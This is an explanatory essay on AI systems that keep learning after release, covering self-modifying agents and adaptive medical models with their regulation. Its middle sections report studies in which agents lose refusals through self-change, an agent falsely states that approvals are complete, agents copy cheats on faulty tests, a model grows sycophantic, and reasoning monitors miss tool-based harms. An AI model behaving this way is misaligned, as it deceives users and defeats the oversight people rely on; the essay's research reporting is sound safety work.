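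The way people used GPT-4o had changed, though. OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority. A model that adapted well to this change would have become more careful about agreeing with someone in distress, but the update made GPT-4o less careful. Ratings from such conversations would not necessarily have helped, because a person whose anger the model has just encouraged may well press thumbs-up.

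Live feedback is more useful when a change makes answers fail visibly. If a popular software library renames a command overnight, Composer's code stops working, users reject it, and within a few cycles training makes the old command less likely, without anyone at Cursor having to foresee the change. A frozen model would keep making the mistake. But user reactions are better at exposing a mistake than at identifying the fix, because the reward can reinforce only what the model tries. If Composer never writes the new name, no user can approve of it, and Composer could avoid the penalty just as well by not using the library. Even a frozen model could use the new command in its first session if it looked up the current documentation.

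### Which models learn from use in late 2026

Most widely used chatbots are still frozen models between releases, as Transformer noted in January 2026. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, complained in June that the big laboratories were throwing away their most valuable data. That is a little too sweeping, since OpenAI had trained on ratings from ChatGPT a year before, but it did so in occasional batches. The published cycles vary widely:

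| Model | What it learned from | Reported cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer, March 2026 | Users' responses to its work | As often as every 5 hours |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 to May 2025 | Thumbs ratings, among many other signals | Five major updates in a year |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6, summer 2026 | Records of how people used Cursor, among other data | A month between versions |

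It is unclear whether Composer still changes every five hours. Composer 2.5 was still available in July 2026, when Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5. They had trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' exchanges with AI agents, so it learned from use, but in one large batch before release. CzechCrunch's *Muskova AI se vrací do hry* reports that Grok 4.6 followed a month later, again with help from Cursor's data. According to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*, Elon Musk also promised noticeable weekly improvements to Grok Build, but he was referring to the software around the model and did not attribute the improvements to user feedback.

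Longer tasks may slow the fastest retraining cycles. Composer usually got a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for half a day gets one reaction at the end, from which Cursor learns more about the result but less about which of the many steps was at fault. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen for this reason. Companies can also let a product learn from each user without retraining the shared model. SpaceXAI says that its Grok Bot, still in beta, can watch a person do a job, save the procedure as a routine and learn from corrections, with no developer checking each change.

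## Language-model agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and weights

A language-model agent can change how it does later jobs without retraining, for example by saving a procedure as a routine. This is possible because the model is only one part of the agent, alongside written instructions, stored notes, and tools, which are programs the agent can run. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents become less safe as they revise these parts or their own weights. It defines "misevolution" as an agent changing itself in ways that lead to unintended and harmful behaviour, even with no attacker involved.

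They write an agent as A = (model, memory, tools, workflow), where the workflow is the sequence of steps it follows on a task. After each task the agent becomes

A′ = f(A, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what it did and r is the feedback. Designers usually choose the update rule f to raise performance over many tasks. If a change raises performance but weakens a safeguard, such a rule will tend to keep it, because the feedback seldom measures the safeguard.

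### Four ways for an agent to change itself

Retraining the model gradually made it less safe. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training, even when the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. When they trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every 10, safety drifted downwards throughout. SEAgent, which operates a desktop computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After training on increasingly difficult tasks, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. A likely reason, given in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, is that later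 learning changes the same weights that store safety training, so catastrophic forgetting can affect that training too.

The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers put these strategies in its context and sent it 160 requests for malicious code. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that ended in a harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful results.

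An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In a simulated customer service job of 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and an agent with that belief may offer refunds to customers who never asked for one. The agent learned this from a single incident, whereas ChatGPT learned flattery from huge numbers of thumbs-up ratings.

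The researchers tested seven leading models for the same weakness, using 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent memories of past actions and their ratings, then a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the models behaved unsafely in these cases without the memories.

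To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder, and could save the program it wrote to do this. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path leading outside the folder. A program that didn't check paths could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Eight models handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the saved tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

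Agents can also take tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then had agents turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that revised a coding agent's workflow 20 times to solve more programming problems. The best workflow made three independent attempts at a task and then chose among them. It looked harmless, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Simple probability may explain much of the fall. If each attempt has a 0.363 chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks an attempt that isn't one whenever it can, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

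0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. The researchers did find that the final step preferred more detailed answers. For example, it chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

### Partial repairs and small samples

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each route. They gave a self-trained model extra safety training, told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, told them to check outside projects for danger, and added a safety instruction to the workflow's final step.

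| Experiment | Measure | Before self-change | After | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained 7B model | Safe answers | – | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Coding agent with memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory | Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Hand-written memories | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside tools, best model | Refusals | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
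| Revised workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Revised workflow | Attack success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory and workflow repairs reversed about a fifth to two fifths of the decline. The instruction to check outside code worked much better, which suggests that the models could often detect the danger but had not looked for it. Almost a third of the malicious projects still got through.

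The coding agent's loss of 45 points over 160 requests is far too large to be chance. But the test only compared a prompt containing the strategies with one that left them out, so any long block of programming advice might have had the same effect. The tool results are less precise because they come from only 25 cases, each worth 4 percentage points. A model that fails 17 of them (68%) could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The models' failure rates ranged from 56% to 76%, so the differences between them mean little.

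The hand-written memories show how an agent behaves once it has a misleading history, but not how often real work would produce one. Model judges also add uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the tool cases and was also one of the models tested, with the lowest unsafe rate. The memory results are more trustworthy because both a person and a model judged those cases.

### An unchanged copy for comparison

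An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task even if it has not changed. To measure the effect of self-change, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (*SEABench*, 2026) gave the same tasks to an agent that could revise itself and to a copy that could not. They criticise Shao and colleagues for not tracing individual failures to particular self-changes.

The agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with linked records of her email, calendar, finances and health. Each of the 48 sequences begins with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent may rewrite its standing instructions, memory or tools. Five safety tests follow, during which it can't make any further changes. The weights stay fixed throughout. The three models tested were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

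In one sequence, Kimi K2.5 had written itself a rule that treated "approval needed" as already covered by the usual delegation limits. The user then asked it to tell a supplier's contact that a contract record was still pending. The agent instead prepared a detailed packet stating that the internal approvals were complete.

The self-changing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote them up to five times in search of failures by the changed agent alone. A fairer count includes every version of the tests they tried:

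| Result over 3,435 attempts by each agent | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-changing agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged agent failed | 242 |

The self-changing agents thus failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). The net difference is 272 failures, but without the paired copies, someone might blame self-change for all 1,105. This comparison is stronger evidence than a list of unsafe actions, though the search for damaging tests probably still inflates the gap. The results also show that the same process can make an agent more useful and less safe.

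Some of the failures are debatable. In one test, a user asked for a casual note telling a friend they would be late for dinner, and explicitly asked for banking details to be included. Grok 4.3, which had written itself a rule to include full details in all such paperwork, put in the user's bank account number. The unchanged agent left the banking details out, which Das and colleagues count as the safe response, though some users would call it disobedience. The safety judge was fairly reliable, missing no failures and raising two false alarms when checked against 70 human judgments.

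### Checking changes before and after they take effect

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the code of a saved tool it runs is flawed. One such tool hid sensitive details only if the agent asked it to. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, which some companies don't release.

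A safeguard can instead test each change before the agent keeps it. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, do this for an agent's safety instructions and its skills, which are short written procedures. The system looks at recent failures, edits one component and leaves the rest alone. It then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. If J is the average score, it keeps the edit only if

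J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ

for a chosen margin δ, and only if safety, ordinary usefulness and the quality of execution have not declined. It stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it, so that developers can reverse it later. A further stage trains the weights to make better use of the edited skills.

On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, a small model called Qwen3.5-4B gave these results:

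| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 56.5 | 83.1 |
| Edited skills, same weights | 77.0% | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Edited skills and retrained weights | 83.8% | 12.3 | 71.3 |

Editing the skills alone produced most of the full method's gain in safety and about half of its loss on harmless tasks. It would be the better choice for many uses, partly because developers can undo it more easily. In a separate test, in which web pages and files contained hidden instructions, the full method reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.4% to 0.8%.

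These experiments began with an agent that complied with harmful requests and made it safer. They did not test whether the procedure stops an agent from becoming less safe as it pursues better performance. The procedure could have blocked the refund shortcut if the test tasks had included an unreasonable request for a refund. But if an edit does harm in one task out of 100, a test on 50 randomly chosen tasks has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it.

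For agents that change their weights, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out the training examples that would change the model most. The method measures the size of each example's gradient and keeps the fifth of the examples closest to the median. Over four successive training tasks, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% under ordinary training. For Llama 3.1 it was 18.3%, compared with 44.2%, with large variation between stages. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for old tasks, gave 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but 40.2% on Llama 3.1, so remembering old tasks does not guarantee that a model stays safe. The experiments used published training sets, and it is unclear how well the method would work on an agent's own experience.

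### Cheating learned from teammates

An agent may also change its behaviour because of what other agents have written. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, and required agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete properly. In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled with whether the automatic check had accepted it.

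Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents had fixed weights, so they were adapting in context to a misleading record. Most experiments used a single model, GPT 5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw one.

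A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat if it stays in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The record had shown them code that passed the faulty test. This is a problem for any system that marks a bad update as rejected but leaves it where agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected cheat would stop the cheating from spreading.

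Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied a cheat that the check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, cheating spread without warnings from one planted cheater to 30% of agents within three rounds after first exposure. With warnings, it stayed at 12%.

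Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. In one experiment, though, a third of the agents cheated without a planted example in the first round, when the record was still empty. They had read in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After Vaid removed that line from the instructions for a later experiment, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record.

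The evidence for a lasting change is weaker. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a permanent shared memory or a training set would have longer-lasting effects.

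### Could an agent's goals change?

Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue in their online series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* that learning after release could change what an agent is trying to achieve. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this might happen.

The simplest risk is uncurated experience. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The post compares this with people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

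An agent might also simplify its values by reflecting on them. The post discusses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a person with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The result could be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as a theory that justifies killing everyone to end suffering. An agent might start reflecting because its goals conflict, its developers encourage it to, it meets a situation in which human preferences are unclear, or it changes its mind about a basic concept such as consciousness. An agent with lasting memory could keep its conclusions after the session ends.

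The post acknowledges that several researchers doubt this would happen, because an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post responds that planning often requires an agent to question its subgoals, so it will at least be able to question goals. This is plausible, but it does not establish that agents would question their highest goals or act on their conclusions.

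New goals could then spread through memory that many agents share. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. The three processes could also reinforce one another.

| Process | What researchers have observed | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated experience | Self-training weakens refusals, and past ratings teach bad shortcuts | Agents come to pursue what their jobs reward as a goal in itself |
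| Reflection | Agents save general rules drawn from single tasks | Agents simplify their deepest values and keep the result |
| Spread through shared memory | Agents copy cheats from a shared record | Lasting goals pass from agent to agent |

A change in behaviour is poor evidence of a change in goals. The refund agent may still have been trying to serve customers well, with a false belief about how to do it. Removing the memory helps to distinguish the two explanations. In the hand-written cases, the unsafe behaviour was absent without the memories, so nothing in the weights had changed. The self-trained models can't be checked this easily, because their new behaviour is in the weights. But a model can lose a habit of refusal without acquiring a new aim. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* describes current models as very weak continual learners, so most of the argument concerns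 future systems.

### Why bounded and readable updates are safer

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are bounded if they cannot take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested before release. They are readable if people or monitoring software can see what the agent has learned. For example, a developer can find and delete the sentence "refunds earn high ratings" in an agent's written notes, but can't easily isolate the same lesson in a model's weights.

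Small changes can add up, as they could across Cursor's frequent releases, so limiting each update does not limit the total change. SafeEvolve limits each edit to one component, yet its collection of skills grew from 26 to 47 in one run. An effective limit would restrict how far the agent can move from the tested version, for instance by capping the size of its memory or by comparing every new version with the original.

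Even when people can read an agent's changes, harmful ones can look harmless. The workflow that refused only 5.6% of malicious requests did, and a tool that makes privacy protection optional might too. Written memories are also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without access to its weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about unreadable shared memory. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the general public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates. That could change if such agents prove much more capable, or if developers of open models release them first. Some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, may also require changing the weights.

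Learning after release could also help developers keep an agent's behaviour in line with what people want. Monitors could inspect readable memories as well as the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent handled a new situation badly, developers could correct it quickly, and the correction might be more reliable than another line in its instructions. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest. But Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that is good at teaching an agent new skills may be less good at teaching it to behave well.

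## Approving medical AI that will change after approval

Regulators of medical devices have to decide which changes to a product need a new review, and this is harder when the product is software that learns. A model that stays fixed may become inaccurate as patients and treatments change, but retraining it may introduce faults that the approved version lacked. The new data may also be misleading, because doctors have been acting on the model's predictions. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* counts over 1,500 AI-enabled devices with US authorisation by April 2026. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a finding that 44.9% of authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates.

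### Heart operations from 2001 to 2011

EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of the period, the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, which was 1.4 times the actual rate of 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, which was 2.7 times the actual rate of 2.8%.

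Since the formula was fixed, its average prediction could rise only if the patients' recorded risk factors changed, which is a covariate shift. But fewer patients died, so patients with the same risk factors were probably surviving more often than before, which is a concept shift. A hospital with ordinary results would look excellent compared with the later predictions.

A model's measured performance can fall without the model itself getting worse. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a formula that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate who will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It covers more than 5 million people a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for scores from December 2016 to 14.3% for those from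 December 2020, which corresponds to 18,288 more false alarms. Nearly all of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

The formula always flags a tenth of patients, so

share of flags that are correct = (share of all cases caught × overall rate of cases) / 0.10

The share of cases caught hardly changed, from 48.4% to 47.8%. But the overall rate of cases fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, which alone would have lowered the share of correct flags from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The formula was ranking patients almost as well as before, so retraining could have done little about the extra false alarms. Kolla and colleagues also found a real fault in the formula, whose predicted risks had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. They suggest recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs without rebuilding it, for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones.

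### One hundred patients with a warning sign

Retraining can make a good model worse even when every record is accurate. Suppose a hospital's model alerts doctors whenever it estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 30% or more. Of 100 patients with a certain warning sign, 50 would deteriorate without extra care. The model sends alerts for all 100, and doctors prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating. The new records show that only 20 of the 100 deteriorated. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 20% and stops sending alerts for patients with the sign.

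| Period | Estimated risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 20 |
| 2, after retraining | 20% | No | 50 |
| 3, after retraining | 50% | Yes | 20 |
| 4, after retraining | 20% | No | 50 |

If each retraining uses only the latest records, the hospital alternates between good and bad periods and loses 30 more patients in each bad one. Keeping the old records only delays the mistake. After n periods with alerts, the pooled estimate is (50 + 20n)/(n + 1) per cent. It falls to 35%, 30% and then 27.5%, so the alerts stop after the third period.

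Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses models of hospital readmission as an example. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe such a model as a "victim of its own success", because it appears less accurate when treatment after an alert prevents the predicted outcome. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that hospitals may end up "updating away useful signals".

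Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, using an invented example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. Retraining on these deaths lowers the prediction to 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records will never show it, because nobody in the group receives ECMO. In the warning-sign example, the mistake at least appears in the next period's records.

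### What simulated hospitals show

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured the effect using records of about 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing "died" to "survived" for some of the patients it had correctly flagged, and retrained it on the altered records. When 5% of correct alerts saved a life, a single retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 44% to 27%.

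This result looks different from the hospital whose alerts stopped because the researchers reset the alert threshold after each retraining so that the model still caught 90% of deaths. A less accurate model can do that only by flagging more people. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so with a fixed threshold they would probably have missed patients instead.

The size of the drop is less certain than it appears. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, and that these patients would die. If one patient in ten dies, neglect would alter roughly four records per thousand patients, about as many as successful alerts did. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also does damage with little or no neglect. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that,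 in the published version, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39%, so the fall from 44% to 27% is at the worse end of that range.

A hospital can have this problem even if it never retrains a model. In another experiment, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the researchers then used the resulting records to build a new model that predicts deaths. Preventing kidney injuries had prevented some deaths, so the records listed some patients who had seemed likely to die as survivors. A reviewer could examine the new model's design closely and find no error, because the problem came from the records. The new model's specificity was 58% instead of 63% when 5% of correct kidney alerts worked, and 54% when half did.

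Models used at the same time also interfere with one another, because treatment prompted by one changes a patient the other has already assessed. When doctors acted on 10% of correct alerts, 141 of 23,053 predictions of death became outdated; when they acted on 75%, 6,962 did. Regulators who review one device at a time would not see this effect.

Retraining works much better when the model has not affected its own data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, then tested it on records from the next six years. The fixed model was right 83.0% of the time, while a version retrained every six months was right 85.9% of the time. Retraining every three months gave no further improvement, at 85.7%. The study used records of past patients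 whose doctors had not seen the predictions, so the model had not influenced who was admitted.

### How to learn what would have happened

To retrain a model safely, a hospital needs to know what would happen to patients without an alert. It can leave patients who had alerts out of the new data, but in the example that removes everyone with the warning sign, so the model can't learn anything about that sign. It can also include in the data which patients had an alert. Vaid and colleagues tried both methods and found that neither fully restored performance.

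Randomised trials supply the missing information, because their control groups show outcomes without the intervention, as *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out. If the hospital randomly withholds alerts from 10 of the 100 patients, about 5 of those 10 will deteriorate, which correctly suggests a risk of 50%, but alerts could have saved about 3 of the 5. A result of 5 out of 10 is also consistent with any true risk between about 19% and 81%, so a useful estimate would need many more patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals to use a model or not, but add that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

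A less costly method compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are almost equally ill but get no alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. It also warns that adapting too early or too often makes a model fit random noise. If 20% of patients deteriorate on average, the number who deteriorate in a group of 100 will vary by chance between about 12 and 28.

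### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. If the agency agrees, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) sets out the current version of this procedure for devices that contain AI.

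One recent case is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, which outlines parts of the body on scans so that doctors can plan cancer treatment. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) presents the software's clearance in August 2026 as a sign that regulators now let medical AI evolve. The term "self-updating" somewhat overstates what the clearance allows, because a plan permits only the changes it describes. The table sets out the three parts of a plan, with an invented example for software of this kind.

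| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the model on images from two new makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | On 300 scans kept out of training, the new outlines must match experts' outlines at least as well as the old ones, for every make of scanner |
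| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | Better outlines on new scanners, possibly worse ones on old scanners; separate results for each make, and a stored copy of the old version |

According to FDA slides on an earlier draft for all devices, the manufacturer has to set the pass mark in advance. This prevents it from choosing a lenient test after seeing the results. A pass mark offers less protection if the manufacturer can keep trying. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or use fresh scans for each.

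This procedure suits outlining software because an outline does not change the patient's anatomy on the scan, so an expert's outline is still a fair standard after the software has been in use. The model that predicts deterioration is a harder case. Suppose its plan requires a new version to match recorded outcomes at least as closely as the old one. On the records from the first period, the old version predicts 50% where the hospital recorded 20%, an error of 30 points. The harmful new version predicts 20% and has no error, so it passes. A plan for such a model is safe only if the protocol tests new versions against outcomes that the alerts have not influenced.

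### Changes that no plan lists

A manufacturer cannot avoid the limits by listing every change it might make. In its draft for all devices, the FDA wanted "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated," according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that the draft treated as unsuitable for a plan, including new patient populations, most changes that may need new clinical data, and changes made to address a safety problem or a recall. Changes outside an authorised plan still need FDA review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

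These are the changes that an unforeseen event is most likely to require. A new disease brings patients unlike any in the training data. An unexpected fault needs a repair that nobody could have described or set a pass mark for in advance. A predetermined plan makes a device more robust to the changes its manufacturer can foresee, as Waymo's blackout marker did for its taxis, but other changes have to go through a slower new review. This is defensible, since a hurried repair to a medical device can hurt more people than the original fault, but somebody has to protect patients until the review is finished.

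Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, began sending more alerts. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was withdrawn after the pandemic changed the data. A hospital can switch a model off without a plan or new data, as long as its staff can do the work without the model. This would be much harder for hospitals that have let those skills lapse.

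Devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images, fit the procedure less well because they can change in so many ways. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model, its prompts and how it retrieves information, among others. Another company may own the underlying model and update it. The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

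The main idea is to assess such a device somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors, because nobody can test every question a patient might ask. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then show that it works in real or realistic care. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more afterwards. This would help with unforeseen changes if the monitoring is good, but successful alerts can distort the monitoring, as with the 100 patients.

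### Articles 15 and 43 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The ECMO example fits this description well because a pessimistic prediction leads to the deaths that seem to confirm it. The warning sign example fits less well. Its alerts were correct, and the records became misleading because the alerts worked. A regulator would probably still consider this a feedback loop, but a manufacturer that checked only for biased outputs could miss it.

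Article 43 resembles the American plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes to the system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 43 therefore shares the American plan's limitation, but because it also covers changes in performance, a provider could commit to a permitted range of behaviour without predicting every update that stays within it.

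Manufacturers have time to prepare because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### A certificate for an earlier version

Both approaches work best when a manufacturer releases a few distinct versions and tests each one. Suppose 500 hospitals use a device. If the manufacturer updates one shared model every three months, there are 4 versions a year to test. If each hospital's copy learns on its own and changes weekly, there are 26,000, and the versions tested at release are soon no longer in use.

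This problem extends well beyond medicine, because language-model agents can lose safeguards as they learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that several other oversight tools become outdated along with the test. Documentation describes an earlier system, and a label such as "version 4" no longer identifies a single system. After an accident, it is hard to tell whether the original training or later learning caused it. Constant testing does not fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from everything it encounters may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them.

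The Initiative suggests that a regulator could require a new test whenever a system has changed by more than a set amount since approval. It also suggests that developers could keep logs of what a system learned, or separate the parts that may learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour. They could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind a safe behaviour are still present, which might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. The Initiative concedes that none of these is fully developed. The limit on change is the closest to current practice, but it requires a measure of change that reflects danger. The size of a change to the weights is not a reliable measure, because a small change can remove a safeguard and a large one can be harmless.

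### Testing where a system could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the trajectory a system follows as it learns. They describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, which combines what it can do with what it tends to do, and the trajectory is how this profile changes with experience. For example, a medical assistant that learned from many sympathetic conversations might become warmer but worse at protecting patients' privacy.

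Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a simulated setting, or sandbox:

1. They put each copy through long periods of use. The inputs can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the system, or depend on what the system itself chooses to do next.
2. The copy learns from this experience as it would after release.
3. At intervals the evaluators pause the learning and test the copy's abilities and habits.
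4. The results form a map of the profiles that the system can reach, and of how likely ordinary or hostile use is to lead to each.

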